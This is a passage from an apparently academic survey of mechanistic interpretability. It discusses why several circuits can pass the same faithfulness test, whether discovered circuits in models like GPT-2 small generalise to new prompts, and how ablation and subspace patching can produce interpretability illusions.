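The conflicts between scores described so far arose mostly because researchers changed the test. A different problem arises if several circuits pass the same test. Passing then can't show that any one of them is the mechanism, because the others passed too. More data may not help, since all the circuits might keep their scores however many prompts researchers add.

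Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine a single value for it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* extends the idea to explanations. A researcher first fixes the queries, the admissible explanations and the error measure. The task is then identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest expected error, apart from differences researchers have agreed to ignore. Whether a task is identifiable depends on both the task and the network. When several explanations tie, the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one arbitrarily.

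### Every circuit in a tiny network

In a small enough network, researchers can test every candidate circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then tested every subgraph by deleting all neurons and connections outside it and running what was left as a standalone network. They found 85 subgraphs that made no mistakes, which they called perfect circuits.

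They next asked what each perfect circuit computes. Working layer by layer, they looked for a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched each neuron's activations. Often more than one gate fits. For example, a neuron that adds its two inputs and outputs 0, 1 or 2 computes OR if we count anything above 0.5 as "on", but AND if we set the cutoff at 1.5. Each choice affects which gates fit the later neurons, so the possibilities multiply. The perfect circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each.

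Researchers can also start from an algorithm and look for neurons that implement it. Méloux and colleagues picked two formulas for XOR and searched for neurons that matched each formula's intermediate steps, accepting only matches with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. They found 159 matches, with at least one for each formula.

These totals probably overstate the disagreement. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that adding a variable with no effect on the output leaves a circuit just as faithful, so some of the 85 circuits may differ only in such variables. The AND and OR interpretations of a neuron that adds are also both true in a sense, and they conflict only because the method reduces a graded quantity to a single bit. In another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tried all 56 formulas up to a certain depth, and four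 fitted. Two of them, which amount to "at least one, and not both" and "not (both or neither)", fit the same neurons with the labels 0 and 1 swapped, so a realist would count them as one explanation. Relabelling doesn't explain all the variety, though, because a single formula could also fit different sets of neurons.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the method that starts from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a somewhat larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. When a network was trained on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, and then levelled off. Language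 models are much larger than these networks but also learn far more tasks, and we can't tell from these experiments which effect would be stronger.

### Two circuits for the indirect object task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately searched for rival circuits in GPT-2 small. (They are not the team that fine-tuned Mistral-7B.) They found one circuit by mask optimisation, then ran the search again with a penalty for reusing its edges:

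loss = task error + a × size + b × incompleteness + c × overlap with the first circuit

The researcher chooses the weights a, b and c. The test zero-ablates every edge outside the circuit and counts a prompt as correct if the right name is more probable than the wrong one.

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| IOI accuracy, circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| IOI accuracy, rest of the network | 46.2% | 45.8% |

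The circuits share 96 edges, or 4.1% of their combined edges. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46, so the overlap is small but about twice what chance would give. On the other tasks, mostly grammatical agreement, the paired circuits shared 5–11% of their edges, and all were at least 91% accurate.

The penalty is only partly responsible for the differences between circuits. Without it, two IOI searches that differed only in their random seed produced perfectly accurate circuits with an overlap of 18.5%. Across 20 searches, only 20 edges appeared in every circuit without the penalty, and 11 with it.

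The two circuits look more alike when compared by components, sharing 64% of their combined nodes, but this is weak evidence of a common mechanism. Each circuit contains about 70% of all the nodes in the graph, and two random selections of that size would share about 54% of their combined nodes.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains many mechanisms for the task, and that all of them are active in normal operation, unlike backup heads. Their completeness scores are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of this claim, in which A and B are parallel routes to the answer and B still works after A is deleted. Deleting A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in place, yet accuracy falls to about chance, even though B can do the task when everything else is off. Either the 96 shared edges matter a great deal, or B works only when other components can't interfere with it.

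### A circuit with three edges

Chen and colleagues also looked for a core shared by their IOI circuits. The 11 edges present in every circuit were enough for over 90% accuracy. They searched exhaustively within those 11 and found a three-edge circuit that was 86.7% accurate. It runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to head 7 in layer 10, then to the output.

The three-edge circuit gives the head no information about where to attend, so under zero ablation the head should attend equally to every token. Its output then depends only on roughly how often each name occurs. The wrong name occurs twice in an IOI prompt and the right name once, so a head that lowers the logit of each name it attends to will lower the wrong name's logit more. In 2022, Wang and colleagues classified this head as a negative name mover, which in the intact model attends mainly to the right name and makes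 that name less likely. The three-edge circuit therefore probably gets its answers through a mechanism that the intact model doesn't use.

These three edges are less clearly indispensable than Chen and colleagues suggest. When they removed all three from the IOI circuits they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%, close to guessing. When they instead banned the edges from the search, it found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy. They then split the prompts by the order of the names, searched each half separately, and found accurate circuits without the three edges. But splitting the prompts makes the task much easier, so these circuits do not count as alternatives that passed the original test. In one half, the right answer is always the first name in the prompt, so a circuit could succeed by always choosing that name.

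Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, while removing any two cut it to about 31%. This is hard to interpret because the edges form a chain, so removing one should already break it.

### A counting argument

Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that we should expect rival circuits. They assume that each edge adds a fixed amount to each of the model's output scores on each prompt, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' effects. Under this assumption, there are far more circuits than noticeably different sums, so many circuits must have nearly the same effect.

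For example, take 20 edges, each of which changes the margin on one prompt by between −1 and 1. There are 184,756 ways to choose a circuit of 10 edges. The sum for each circuit lies between −10 and 10, and rounding it to the nearest 0.1 leaves only 201 possible values. At least 920 circuits must therefore have the same rounded value. In general, two circuits with s edges must match if

number of circuits with s edges > (2sB/δ + 1)^D

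where B is the largest effect an edge can have, δ is the width of the rounding step, and D is how many output scores the test checks over all prompts. If enough circuits have the same rounded scores, some pair of them must also have few edges in common. Small differences in the scores don't matter as long as they are too small to change the model's answer.

The argument shows that two circuits match each other, but their match to the full model is an assumption. The guarantee also weakens quickly as the test grows, because D is an exponent. With two prompts, the example has 40,401 possible pairs of rounded values, so at least five circuits must match. With three, there are over eight million combinations, more than the number of circuits, so the guarantee disappears. Counting each head and MLP block as one removable part, GPT-2 small has 156 parts and fewer than 10^47 circuits. If the test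 checks one score per prompt and rounding leaves 100 possible values for each, 24 prompts are enough to remove the guarantee. Circuits may still match on longer tests, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### Different neurons that change the same answer

In a second experiment, Yavuz asked how much of a group of neurons is needed to change a model's answer. The questions took two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, but answering requires first working out that the main character is Simba. For each question, Yavuz picked 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" This usually made the model prefer "Simba", whereas replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never did.

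Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all:

| Model | Answers changed by all 12 neurons | Smallest subset that changes the answer | Answers that two separate subsets can each change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1–6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1–8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1–7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

Separate subsets were more common when the model was less confident. They existed for 13 of the 15 answers with an original margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the results, so this finding is exploratory.

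The neurons' effects roughly add up, which could explain why two separate sets each change the answer. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin is 5.5, any six neurons change the answer, so the 12 can be split into two separate sets that each work. If the margin is 7.5, it takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight share at least four. The neurons do the same thing in both cases, so two separate sufficient sets needn't mean that the model has a spare mechanism.

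These subsets change an answer instead of preserving it, so they are not circuits in the usual sense. The results also cover only the 12 neurons selected for each question, so the model may have separate subsets elsewhere, even for questions where Yavuz found none.

### What the discovery method contributes

If many circuits can pass the same test, the search method may determine which one researchers find. Li and Subramani compared circuits found by EAP-IG and RelP, which replaces the gradient with a signal designed to conserve the total contribution from layer to layer. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, compared with 0.56 between one method's circuits for two different tasks. When the units were single neurons, the overlap between methods was only 0.16. Even on a single example, the methods' rankings of components were weakly correlated (0.36).

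This is partly because EAP-IG tends to select MLP blocks, which made up over 93% of its circuits in the two Gemma models. Most tasks probably need these blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components that appeared in the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks were MLP blocks.

The low overlap between methods is weaker evidence for rival mechanisms than the GPT-2 circuits are. Li and Subramani built each circuit from the components that a method ranked highest and did not require the circuits to reach a common faithfulness score. The overlap may therefore be low because one method estimates importance badly.

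*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports a more controlled comparison. It used ACDC to find 75 circuits in five Pythia models for one task, copying the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the same sequence. Only the words varied, from rare to common, with three samples at each frequency level. The circuits had different edges, even when they came from words of similar frequency. But circuits found with rare words also worked on common ones and vice versa, and in the four larger models the edges shared across most frequency levels recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same procedure did detect a difference in small transformers known to use two separate mechanisms.

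These circuits appear to share a common core and have some optional edges, and the paper suggests that ACDC picks from a set of interchangeable circuits. We can't assume the same elsewhere, because the IOI circuits Mahale compared came from different setups and were not interchangeable.

### Redundancy, a weak test or a constructed circuit

Several circuits might pass the same test because the model does the same job in several ways. The backup name movers show that GPT-2 small has some redundancy. But the test may also be too weak to distinguish a right description from a wrong one, or the search may build a working circuit out of parts that normally do something else.

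Chen and colleagues provide evidence that the overlap between circuits depends heavily on the metric. They ran Edge Pruning, another mask optimisation method, on IOI with different random seeds. When circuits only had to produce the right name, the least similar pair had an overlap of 0.064. When they had to match the full model's probabilities for every token, as measured by KL divergence, the lowest overlap was 0.340. A circuit can be accurate with any margin, and any probabilities for the other words, as long as the right name stays ahead. Matching the whole output rules out many of these circuits, though circuits that overlap by a third are still mostly different.

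The choice of ablation also affects how much the circuits overlap. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues ran ACDC repeatedly and changed only the order in which it examined the heads within a layer, which has no meaning in the network. With resample ablation, 174 of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one run appeared in every run (29%). With zero ablation, 302 of 6,951 did (4%), and the circuits were about six times as large. Zero ablation removes the constant signals that later components rely on, such as k in the toy model, so a circuit has to supply them itself, and there may be many ways to do so.

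The main comparison of circuits A and B used accuracy and zero ablation together, which made it particularly likely to find rival circuits. Its search could also adjust more than 32,000 edges to get the right answers, and a search like this can find working circuits even in networks with random weights. The three-edge circuit also looks constructed rather than discovered, because it seems to use a negative name mover in a way the intact model does not.

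The evidence suggests that different circuits pass because the test is weak and the search is powerful, more than because the model contains two complete copies of the mechanism. This doesn't mean there is only one circuit, since the overlap stayed well below 100% under the stricter metric and in the ACDC runs.

### Choosing the smallest circuit or adding interventions

Preferring the smallest circuit that passes may not settle the choice, because several circuits can tie for smallest. In the earlier example of a network whose output is 1 if either A or B is 1, the circuit with only A and the circuit with only B are equally small. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that swapping A and B leaves this network unchanged, so no preference that treats A and B alike can choose between the two circuits. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity didn't single out one explanation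 in their experiments either, and they question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

The smallest circuit can also be the wrong one. The three-edge circuit, for example, is much smaller than A or B but probably describes the intact model worse. Finding the smallest circuit is computationally intractable as well, so *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* drops minimality from its definition of a circuit.

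Adding interventions is more promising. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends limiting the allowed explanations when many flexible ones fit the same observations, and asking more causal questions when several parts of a network could each produce the behaviour alone. In the example with A and B, asking such questions ruled out both small circuits.

Interchange interventions don't always separate competing algorithms, because more than one can get a perfect score. In the XOR network, 159 matches did. Nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate redundant pathways in a large model. Still, Chen and colleagues judged their IOI circuits mainly by whether the circuits gave the right answer. Checking how well each circuit predicts the effect of changing single components in the full model might separate circuit A from circuit B, or reject both.

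### How the three views respond

Realists can say that a test many circuits pass is a bad test, and that passing it doesn't show that the model uses a given circuit. They still need better evidence to identify the right one. Realists could also agree with Chen and colleagues that the computation is spread over many partly redundant paths, since this is a claim about the model. The true circuit might then be too large to be much use as an explanation. The shared core in the Pythia models suits realists better, because it is small and most of the circuits contain it.

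Rival circuits show that the model and the question together may determine only a set of circuits, which is still consistent with the relational view. Which circuit researchers publish then depends on a random seed or the order in which an algorithm visits the heads. Relationalists should therefore make claims about the whole set. For example, "Every circuit that passes this test contains this edge" can be true even if there is no unique circuit.

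Pragmatists don't need a unique circuit. Méloux and colleagues compare rival explanations to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Physicists can therefore use whichever is more convenient. Circuits A and B are not equivalent in this sense, because the test compared their answers only on IOI prompts with everything else off. Someone who wants to stop GPT-2 small from doing the task could delete either circuit, since both deletions reduce accuracy to about chance. But someone who wants to predict the model's answer to an unfamiliar kind of prompt may get different predictions from A and B, and can't use their identical scores to choose between them.

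## Whether a circuit holds for inputs it was not found on

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit using prompts from 15 templates. Calling it "the circuit for indirect object identification" might mean only that its heads preserve the behaviour on prompts like those. It might also mean that they preserve it on every input that fits the task description, including sentences that no template would produce. Or it might mean that the heads are specific to this task, which would be false if deleting them damaged arithmetic just as badly. A faithfulness score directly supports only the claim about the sampled prompts.

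### Repeating the other name

If the model discards whichever name occurs twice, as the usual explanation of the IOI circuit says, it should struggle when both names occur twice. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this by adding a second mention of "Mary" to the usual prompts. The new text, "Mary was happy", comes after John and Mary go to the store and before John gives someone a drink. A harder version also adds "Mary sat on a bench", so that "Mary" occurs three times and an algorithm that discards the most repeated name should answer "John".

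| Prompts | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, original circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The full model did worse on the longer prompts, though a logit difference of 2.118 still means odds of about 8 to 1 for the right name. The circuit did nearly as well as before, even though its supposed algorithm should fail on these prompts.

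It did so because of the ablation. In the original prompts only "John" is repeated, so the circuit includes the connections that carry information from the second "John" to the duplicate token heads, but none from a second "Mary". When Nainani and colleagues mean-ablated everything outside the circuit, they removed the signal that "Mary" was repeated too. In the full model, one S-inhibition head attends about equally to the two repeated names, but in the circuit it attends mainly to "John", which leads to the right answer.

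Nainani and colleagues then searched for circuits on the new prompts. Both new circuits kept all 26 heads and all 110 connections of the original. One added 10 connections from the second "Mary", and the other added those and 10 more from the third, so they shared 92% and 85% of their connections with the original. The researchers concluded that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. That is reasonable as a claim about the heads, most of which kept their roles. But the original connections give a misleading picture of the model on these prompts, and the three-step algorithm doesn't explain how the model chooses between two repeated names. The researchers suspect that the choice depends on a head in an early layer that favours whichever name came first.

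### Average and worst cases

A circuit can also fail on prompts from its own templates. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched for the inputs on which three published circuits differ most from the full model. One circuit performs IOI, another completes "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year, and the third continues the documentation ("docstring") of a Python function in a small attention-only model. The paper paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, used resample ablation, and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the model's.

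| Circuit | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

The later-year circuit held up well, giving the same top answer as the model even in its ten worst cases. These cases were predictable, because they involved years like 1694 that leave few valid answers. The worst IOI prompt looks ordinary: "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model's top answer was "Tiffany" and the circuit's was "them". But in two of the ten worst IOI pairs, the circuit's top answer was still the right name, which is hard to reconcile with a divergence above 13. The divergence figures are probably more reliable for comparing circuits than as absolute distances.

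uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that the worst IOI prompts often involve a kiss or a necklace, and suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Another pattern fits all ten pairs. The right answer is always a woman's name and the corrupted prompt contains only men's names, so the missing components may carry information about gender.

Some of the failure comes from the pairing of clean and corrupted IOI prompts. The original studies kept the place and object the same in both prompts. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso let them differ, which they argue is fair because the published explanation doesn't depend on either. When they restored the original pairing, the mean IOI divergence fell from 5.15 to 0.59, but the worst pair was still about 15 standard deviations above the mean, so a circuit can do well on average and still fail badly on a few prompts.

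Random sampling can bound how common such failures are. To find an upper bound on the 99th percentile of divergence, a researcher draws independent pairs, sorts their divergences, and takes the value 99.5% of the way up the list. This value is too low only if at least 99.5% of the sampled pairs fall below the true 99th percentile, and each pair has a 99% chance of doing so. By the binomial distribution, 1,049 pairs are enough to keep this risk to 5%. But the method does not bound the divergence on the worst 1% of inputs, or on inputs from any other distribution.

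### One circuit for two tasks

Discovery methods usually return one circuit even when a dataset contains prompts that the model handles in different ways. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) showed this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by mixing unrelated tasks. One was addition, such as "10 + 50 =". Another was entity binding, in which the model has to match items to their locations. For example, a prompt puts medicine in box D and a rose in box C, and the model has to name what box D contains. They used EAP-IG to find a circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each task, and then one for an even mix of the two. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's edges, and they scored it on new prompts with the normalised formula.

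| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit is almost useless on the other task, but the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. You can't tell from its scores that it covers two tasks.

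The mixed circuit is mostly a combination of the two single-task circuits. Of its edges, 28% were in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. The mixed circuit contains only 43% of the addition circuit's edges but has the same score on addition, so at this circuit size, more than half of the addition circuit's edges were replaceable.

EAP-IG gave similar results for all ten pairs of tasks that Rai and colleagues tested across three models. No mixed circuit scored below 0.46 on either of its tasks, while 13 of the 20 off-task scores for single-task circuits were below 0.30. The mixture didn't have to be even. In GPT-2 small, a circuit found on data with 30% IOI prompts reached 88% of the IOI score of a circuit found on IOI alone. A slower method that ablates each edge directly gave the same pattern on the one pair they tried, and EAP,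 a cruder version of EAP-IG, did so for seven pairs out of nine. Mixing didn't always go unnoticed, though. On addition and entity binding, the mixed EAP circuit scored 0.71 and 0.08, so the method had in effect picked one of the tasks.

### Variants of a single task

Researchers treat all IOI prompts as one task. To test whether a circuit holds across different prompts for the same task, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, entity binding, addition and continuing a repeated list. The variants differed in complexity, syntax or vocabulary. For IOI, the researchers added a third person, reversed the order of the names, or replaced the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". For entity binding, they varied the number of boxes or which of eight boxes the question was about. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants that differed in only one respect.

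Write C_i for the circuit found on variant i, and D_j for the test prompts of variant j. The measure is how far the imported circuit falls short of the local one on the same prompts:

shortfall = faithfulness of C_j on D_j − faithfulness of C_i on D_j

A small shortfall could be due to chance, since each variant had only 200 test prompts. To allow for this, Rai and colleagues drew two random samples from a variant's test prompts, with repeats allowed, and compared the local circuit's scores on the two. They did this 2,000 times. The variant's "noise floor" is the value that 95% of the differences stayed below. A transfer counts as a failure only if the shortfall exceeds the larger of the two variants' floors. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points. They dropped one pair because a denominator close to zero had pushed its floor to about 122 points.

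| Task | Transfers both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated lists | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a typical case of a circuit transferring in only one direction. On questions about the eighth box, the first-box circuit scored 0.27, compared with 0.93 for the eighth-box circuit. On questions about the first box, the eighth-box circuit scored 1.22, compared with 0.80 for the first-box circuit. Rai and colleagues suggest that in such cases one mechanism may include the other, or the two may partly overlap.

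They consider the seven pairs that transfer in neither direction the strongest evidence of separate mechanisms. Three of the seven, one in each model, come from replacing names with letters in IOI. The drop is large in GPT-2 small, where the circuit for names scores 0.56 on letters and the local circuit scores 0.83. Other failures are marginal. In Qwen, the circuit for the eighth box scores 0.92 on the fourth, against 0.98 for the local circuit, and this 6-point gap counts as a failure because it exceeds the 5.3-point floor.

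The test has two weaknesses. First, the noise floor covers the choice of test prompts but not the choice of prompts used to find the circuit, so a second circuit for the same variant might also fall short. This seems to matter, because when Rai and colleagues split one variant's prompts in half, the circuits from the two halves had an overlap of only 0.58, close to the median of 0.55 for variants that transfer one way. Second, a local circuit isn't always the best one. In GPT-2 small, one of the circuits for a different name order scored 0.89 on IOI prompts with an extra sentence, while the local circuit scored 0.56.

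The test also counts only shortfalls, so an imported circuit passes however far it overshoots the model. The original IOI circuit, which scores 2.586 on the prompts that mention Mary three times, would pass on them even though the ablation was raising that score. Some of the 43 two-way transfers may have passed by overshooting in this way.

### Grouping prompts before the search

Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts first and then finding a circuit for each group. Their procedure has four steps:

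1. For each prompt, estimate how much every edge contributes to the answer.
2. Keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total, and record only which edges are in it.
3. Compress these records to 20 numbers per prompt and group similar prompts with a standard clustering algorithm.
4. Run an ordinary discovery method on each group.

On a mixture of IOI and repeated-list prompts in GPT-2 small, Rai and colleagues' algorithm produced seven groups, each containing prompts from only one task. It worked less well within a task. For the seven pairs of variants that transferred in neither direction, it mostly separated the two variants, and in four of the seven the resulting circuits clearly specialised in different variants. Splitting the prompts at random produced a boundary in two of the seven. For the other pairs, the algorithm's groups were not consistently better structured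 than random ones. Rai and colleagues also set the number of variants to look for within each task, which a researcher studying a new task wouldn't know. They treat the groups as hypotheses about the model's mechanisms.

Another approach is to find a separate circuit for each prompt. The method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) works back from the answer and identifies, for each attention head, which earlier outputs made it attend where it did. It needs only one run of the model and no corrupted prompts. Each edge in the resulting circuit is a signal, the part of a component's output that affects a head's attention.

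In GPT-2 small, the IOI circuits fell into two clear groups according to which name came first. In Pythia-160M, they fell into many small groups according to the wording of the template. The two GPT-2 groups shared many heads, but one name mover received very different signals in each. When the right answer was the second name in the sentence, as in "Jack and Kelly", the signals marked it as the second item in a pair. When it was the first, the signals were vaguer structural cues. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and 63% of those for GPT-2 passed a statistical check, so Franco and colleagues call them suggestive.

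Rai and colleagues found the two orders less clearly separated in GPT-2. Their circuit for prompts that begin "When John and Mary" scored 0.55 on the opposite order, close to the 0.59 scored by the circuit found on that order. Transfer failed only in the other direction, where the circuit for the opposite order scored 0.52 and the circuit for "When John and Mary" prompts scored 0.85. The results are compatible, because an edge between two heads can stay in the circuit while the signal it carries changes. Whether GPT-2 has one circuit for both orders depends on whether a circuit is defined by its edges or by the signals they carry.

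### Whether a circuit is specific to its task

To find out whether circuits belong to particular tasks, Li and Subramani started from circuits for single prompts, each made up of the top 10% of units. Their task circuit contains every unit that appears in at least half of these. "Reuse" is the share of a typical prompt's circuit that is also in the task circuit. For specificity, they compared the damage from ablating a task's own circuit with the damage from ablating the circuits of five other tasks:

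specificity gap for task A = accuracy lost on A when ablating A's circuit − average accuracy lost on A when ablating another task's circuit

A gap of zero means A's circuit matters no more to A than the other circuits do. The table gives median reuse and average gaps, in percentage points, across six tasks and five models.

| Units | Discovery method | Reuse | Gap, zero ablation | Gap, mean ablation |
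|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks are consistent from prompt to prompt but hardly specific to a task. Circuits made of neurons are specific to their task but capture very little of what the model uses on any one prompt. Both findings hold for either ablation and either discovery method.

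The circuits are consistent partly because there are so few parts to choose from. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and its EAP-IG circuits contain 24 units, nearly all MLP blocks. Any two selections of 24 blocks from 26 share at least 22, whatever the prompt or task. High reuse and low specificity are therefore almost guaranteed here, so neither is much evidence of how the model does IOI or addition.

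Some tasks are exceptions to the pattern. Addition has some heads and MLP blocks of its own. Ablating the components in the addition circuit but not in another task's circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on other tasks. In contrast, ablating the IOI neuron circuit didn't reduce accuracy on IOI at all.

Li and Subramani's experiment with sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B suggests that averaging over many prompts can produce a circuit that describes what the prompts have in common but leaves out how the model solves them. They found 256 features that recurred in the circuits of at least half of the indirect object identification (IOI) prompts. Ablating all 256 left accuracy at 100%, while ablating each prompt's own top features made the right name far less likely. They concluded that the recurring features encode the template and that the features that pick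 out the right name differ from prompt to prompt.

A circuit with low specificity may still be real. Li and Subramani point out that a model may reuse general-purpose steps across many tasks, such as retrieving an item from earlier in the text, and that this may help it generalise. The problem would then be the circuit's label, which would be too narrow.

### What a failure to transfer shows

When a circuit fails on new inputs, the model may be using a different mechanism for them. The task may also group together cases that the model processes separately, or the circuit may be overfitted to the prompts used to find it.

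The extra-"Mary" experiment is a clear case of fitting. The original circuit lacked certain connections because the original prompts could be completed without them, and the model used the same heads on both kinds of prompt. A simple check for fitting is to find a second circuit on fresh prompts of the original kind. If the second circuit does as badly on the new inputs as the first, the failure is less likely to be due to chance in the choice of prompts. But this check wouldn't have caught the missing "Mary" connections, because fresh prompts from the same templates would also lack a second "Mary". Catching them requires prompts that vary something the original prompts held constant.

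Two circuits with different components may still use the same mechanism. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) compared circuits for answering the same question about a text and about an image, such as how many bananas there are. In three models that accept both, the circuits shared only 18% of their components on average. Swapping the parts that process the question, or those that produce the answer, between the circuits hardly changed faithfulness, but swapping the parts that process the text or image itself lowered it considerably. So components that barely overlap can do the same job, and swapping them is better evidence about mechanisms than an overlap score.

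It can also be unclear how many mechanisms there are. Qwen's entity-binding circuits for neighbouring box positions had an overlap of 0.60 to 0.76. The overlap fell steadily with distance, to 0.41 between the first and eighth boxes, and transfer weakened in the same way. This looks more like gradual change than a switch between two mechanisms, so any boundary between them would be somewhat arbitrary.

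On the realist view, a correct circuit should work wherever the model uses the mechanism it describes, and different methods should find the same boundaries between mechanisms. Results on name order in GPT-2 small give this view some support. Miller and colleagues found that name order affected the circuit's score, Ge and colleagues found different features for each order, and Franco and colleagues found two groups without using ablation. The clustering results support the view less, since the groups within a task were often no better structured than random ones.

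The relational view predicts that circuits will change when the prompts do, because it treats the input distribution as part of the question a circuit answers. On this view, the mixed circuit for addition and entity binding is correct for that mix of prompts, though the mix is an odd one to ask about. Someone can still make a claim about every IOI sentence, but they have to define which sentences count and test a sample drawn from all of them. The relational view doesn't predict which circuits will transfer, however. It is equally compatible with the results for repeated lists, where all nine pairs transferred both ways, and for IOI, where only three of 21 did.

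Pragmatists would expect the importance of a failure to depend on what the circuit is used for. Missing 1% of prompts may not matter in a summary of how GPT-2 usually handles names, but it matters a great deal in a safeguard, because attackers and optimisation processes are good at finding such cases, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso note. A failure to transfer can also be useful. Once Nikankin and colleagues knew that image processing was the part that differed, they copied the model's later representations of the image back into earlier layers. On average, this closed about a third of the accuracy gap between images and text, without any retraining.

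## Whether an intervention can produce the effect it reports

Ablating or patching part of a network changes the network, and the changed version may reach its answer by a route that the original never takes. An interpretability illusion is an explanation that passes its test without describing how the network computes the behaviour. Some illusions come entirely from the way researchers set up the test, while others occur because the test brings out something the network can do but normally doesn't. The score can be equally good either way, so detecting an illusion takes a further check, which depends on how the illusion arises.

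### A neuron whose meaning changes with the corpus

Some illusions arise without any intervention. To find out what a neuron does, researchers often collect the sentences that activate it most and look for what they have in common. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) found that this method can mislead. In BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, a neuron or a weighted combination of neurons can seem to encode one simple concept on one collection of text and a different concept on another. The paper traces the problem partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the collections, each of which covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences.

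Suppose a neuron responds equally to dates and to song titles. In a collection of articles about battles, the sentences that activate it most all contain dates, and in a collection of music reviews they all contain song titles. A label based on either collection leaves out half of what the neuron does. The choice of text makes the neuron look simpler than it is, and the obvious check is to repeat the labeling on several very different collections.

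Labels for the parts of a circuit carry the same risk if they come from a single set of templates. Wang and colleagues had some protection because they also fed names directly through the weights of the name movers, a test that didn't depend on the wording of any prompt.

### Patching along a single direction

Because one neuron often has several functions, many researchers look for features in weighted combinations of neurons, called directions. They then patch only the part of an activation that lies along the chosen direction. A popular method, distributed alignment search (DAS), uses gradient descent to adjust the direction until patching along it changes the model's answers as a proposed algorithm predicts.

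*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can succeed along a direction the model doesn't use. Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first outputs 1 when Mary's name comes first in a prompt and −1 when John's does, but nothing later in the network uses its output. The second would change the model's answer if its output changed, but it stays at 0 on every real prompt, so the layer plays no part in the answer. Makelov and colleagues call the first neuron's direction causally disconnected and the second's dormant.

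Now we patch along the diagonal direction (1, 1), from a John-first prompt into a Mary-first prompt. Each activation splits into a part along the diagonal and a remainder at right angles to it:

Mary first: (1, 0) = (½, ½) + (½, −½)

John first: (−1, 0) = (−½, −½) + (−½, ½)

The patch takes the diagonal part from the John-first activation and keeps the remainder of the Mary-first one:

patched: (−½, −½) + (½, −½) = (0, −1)

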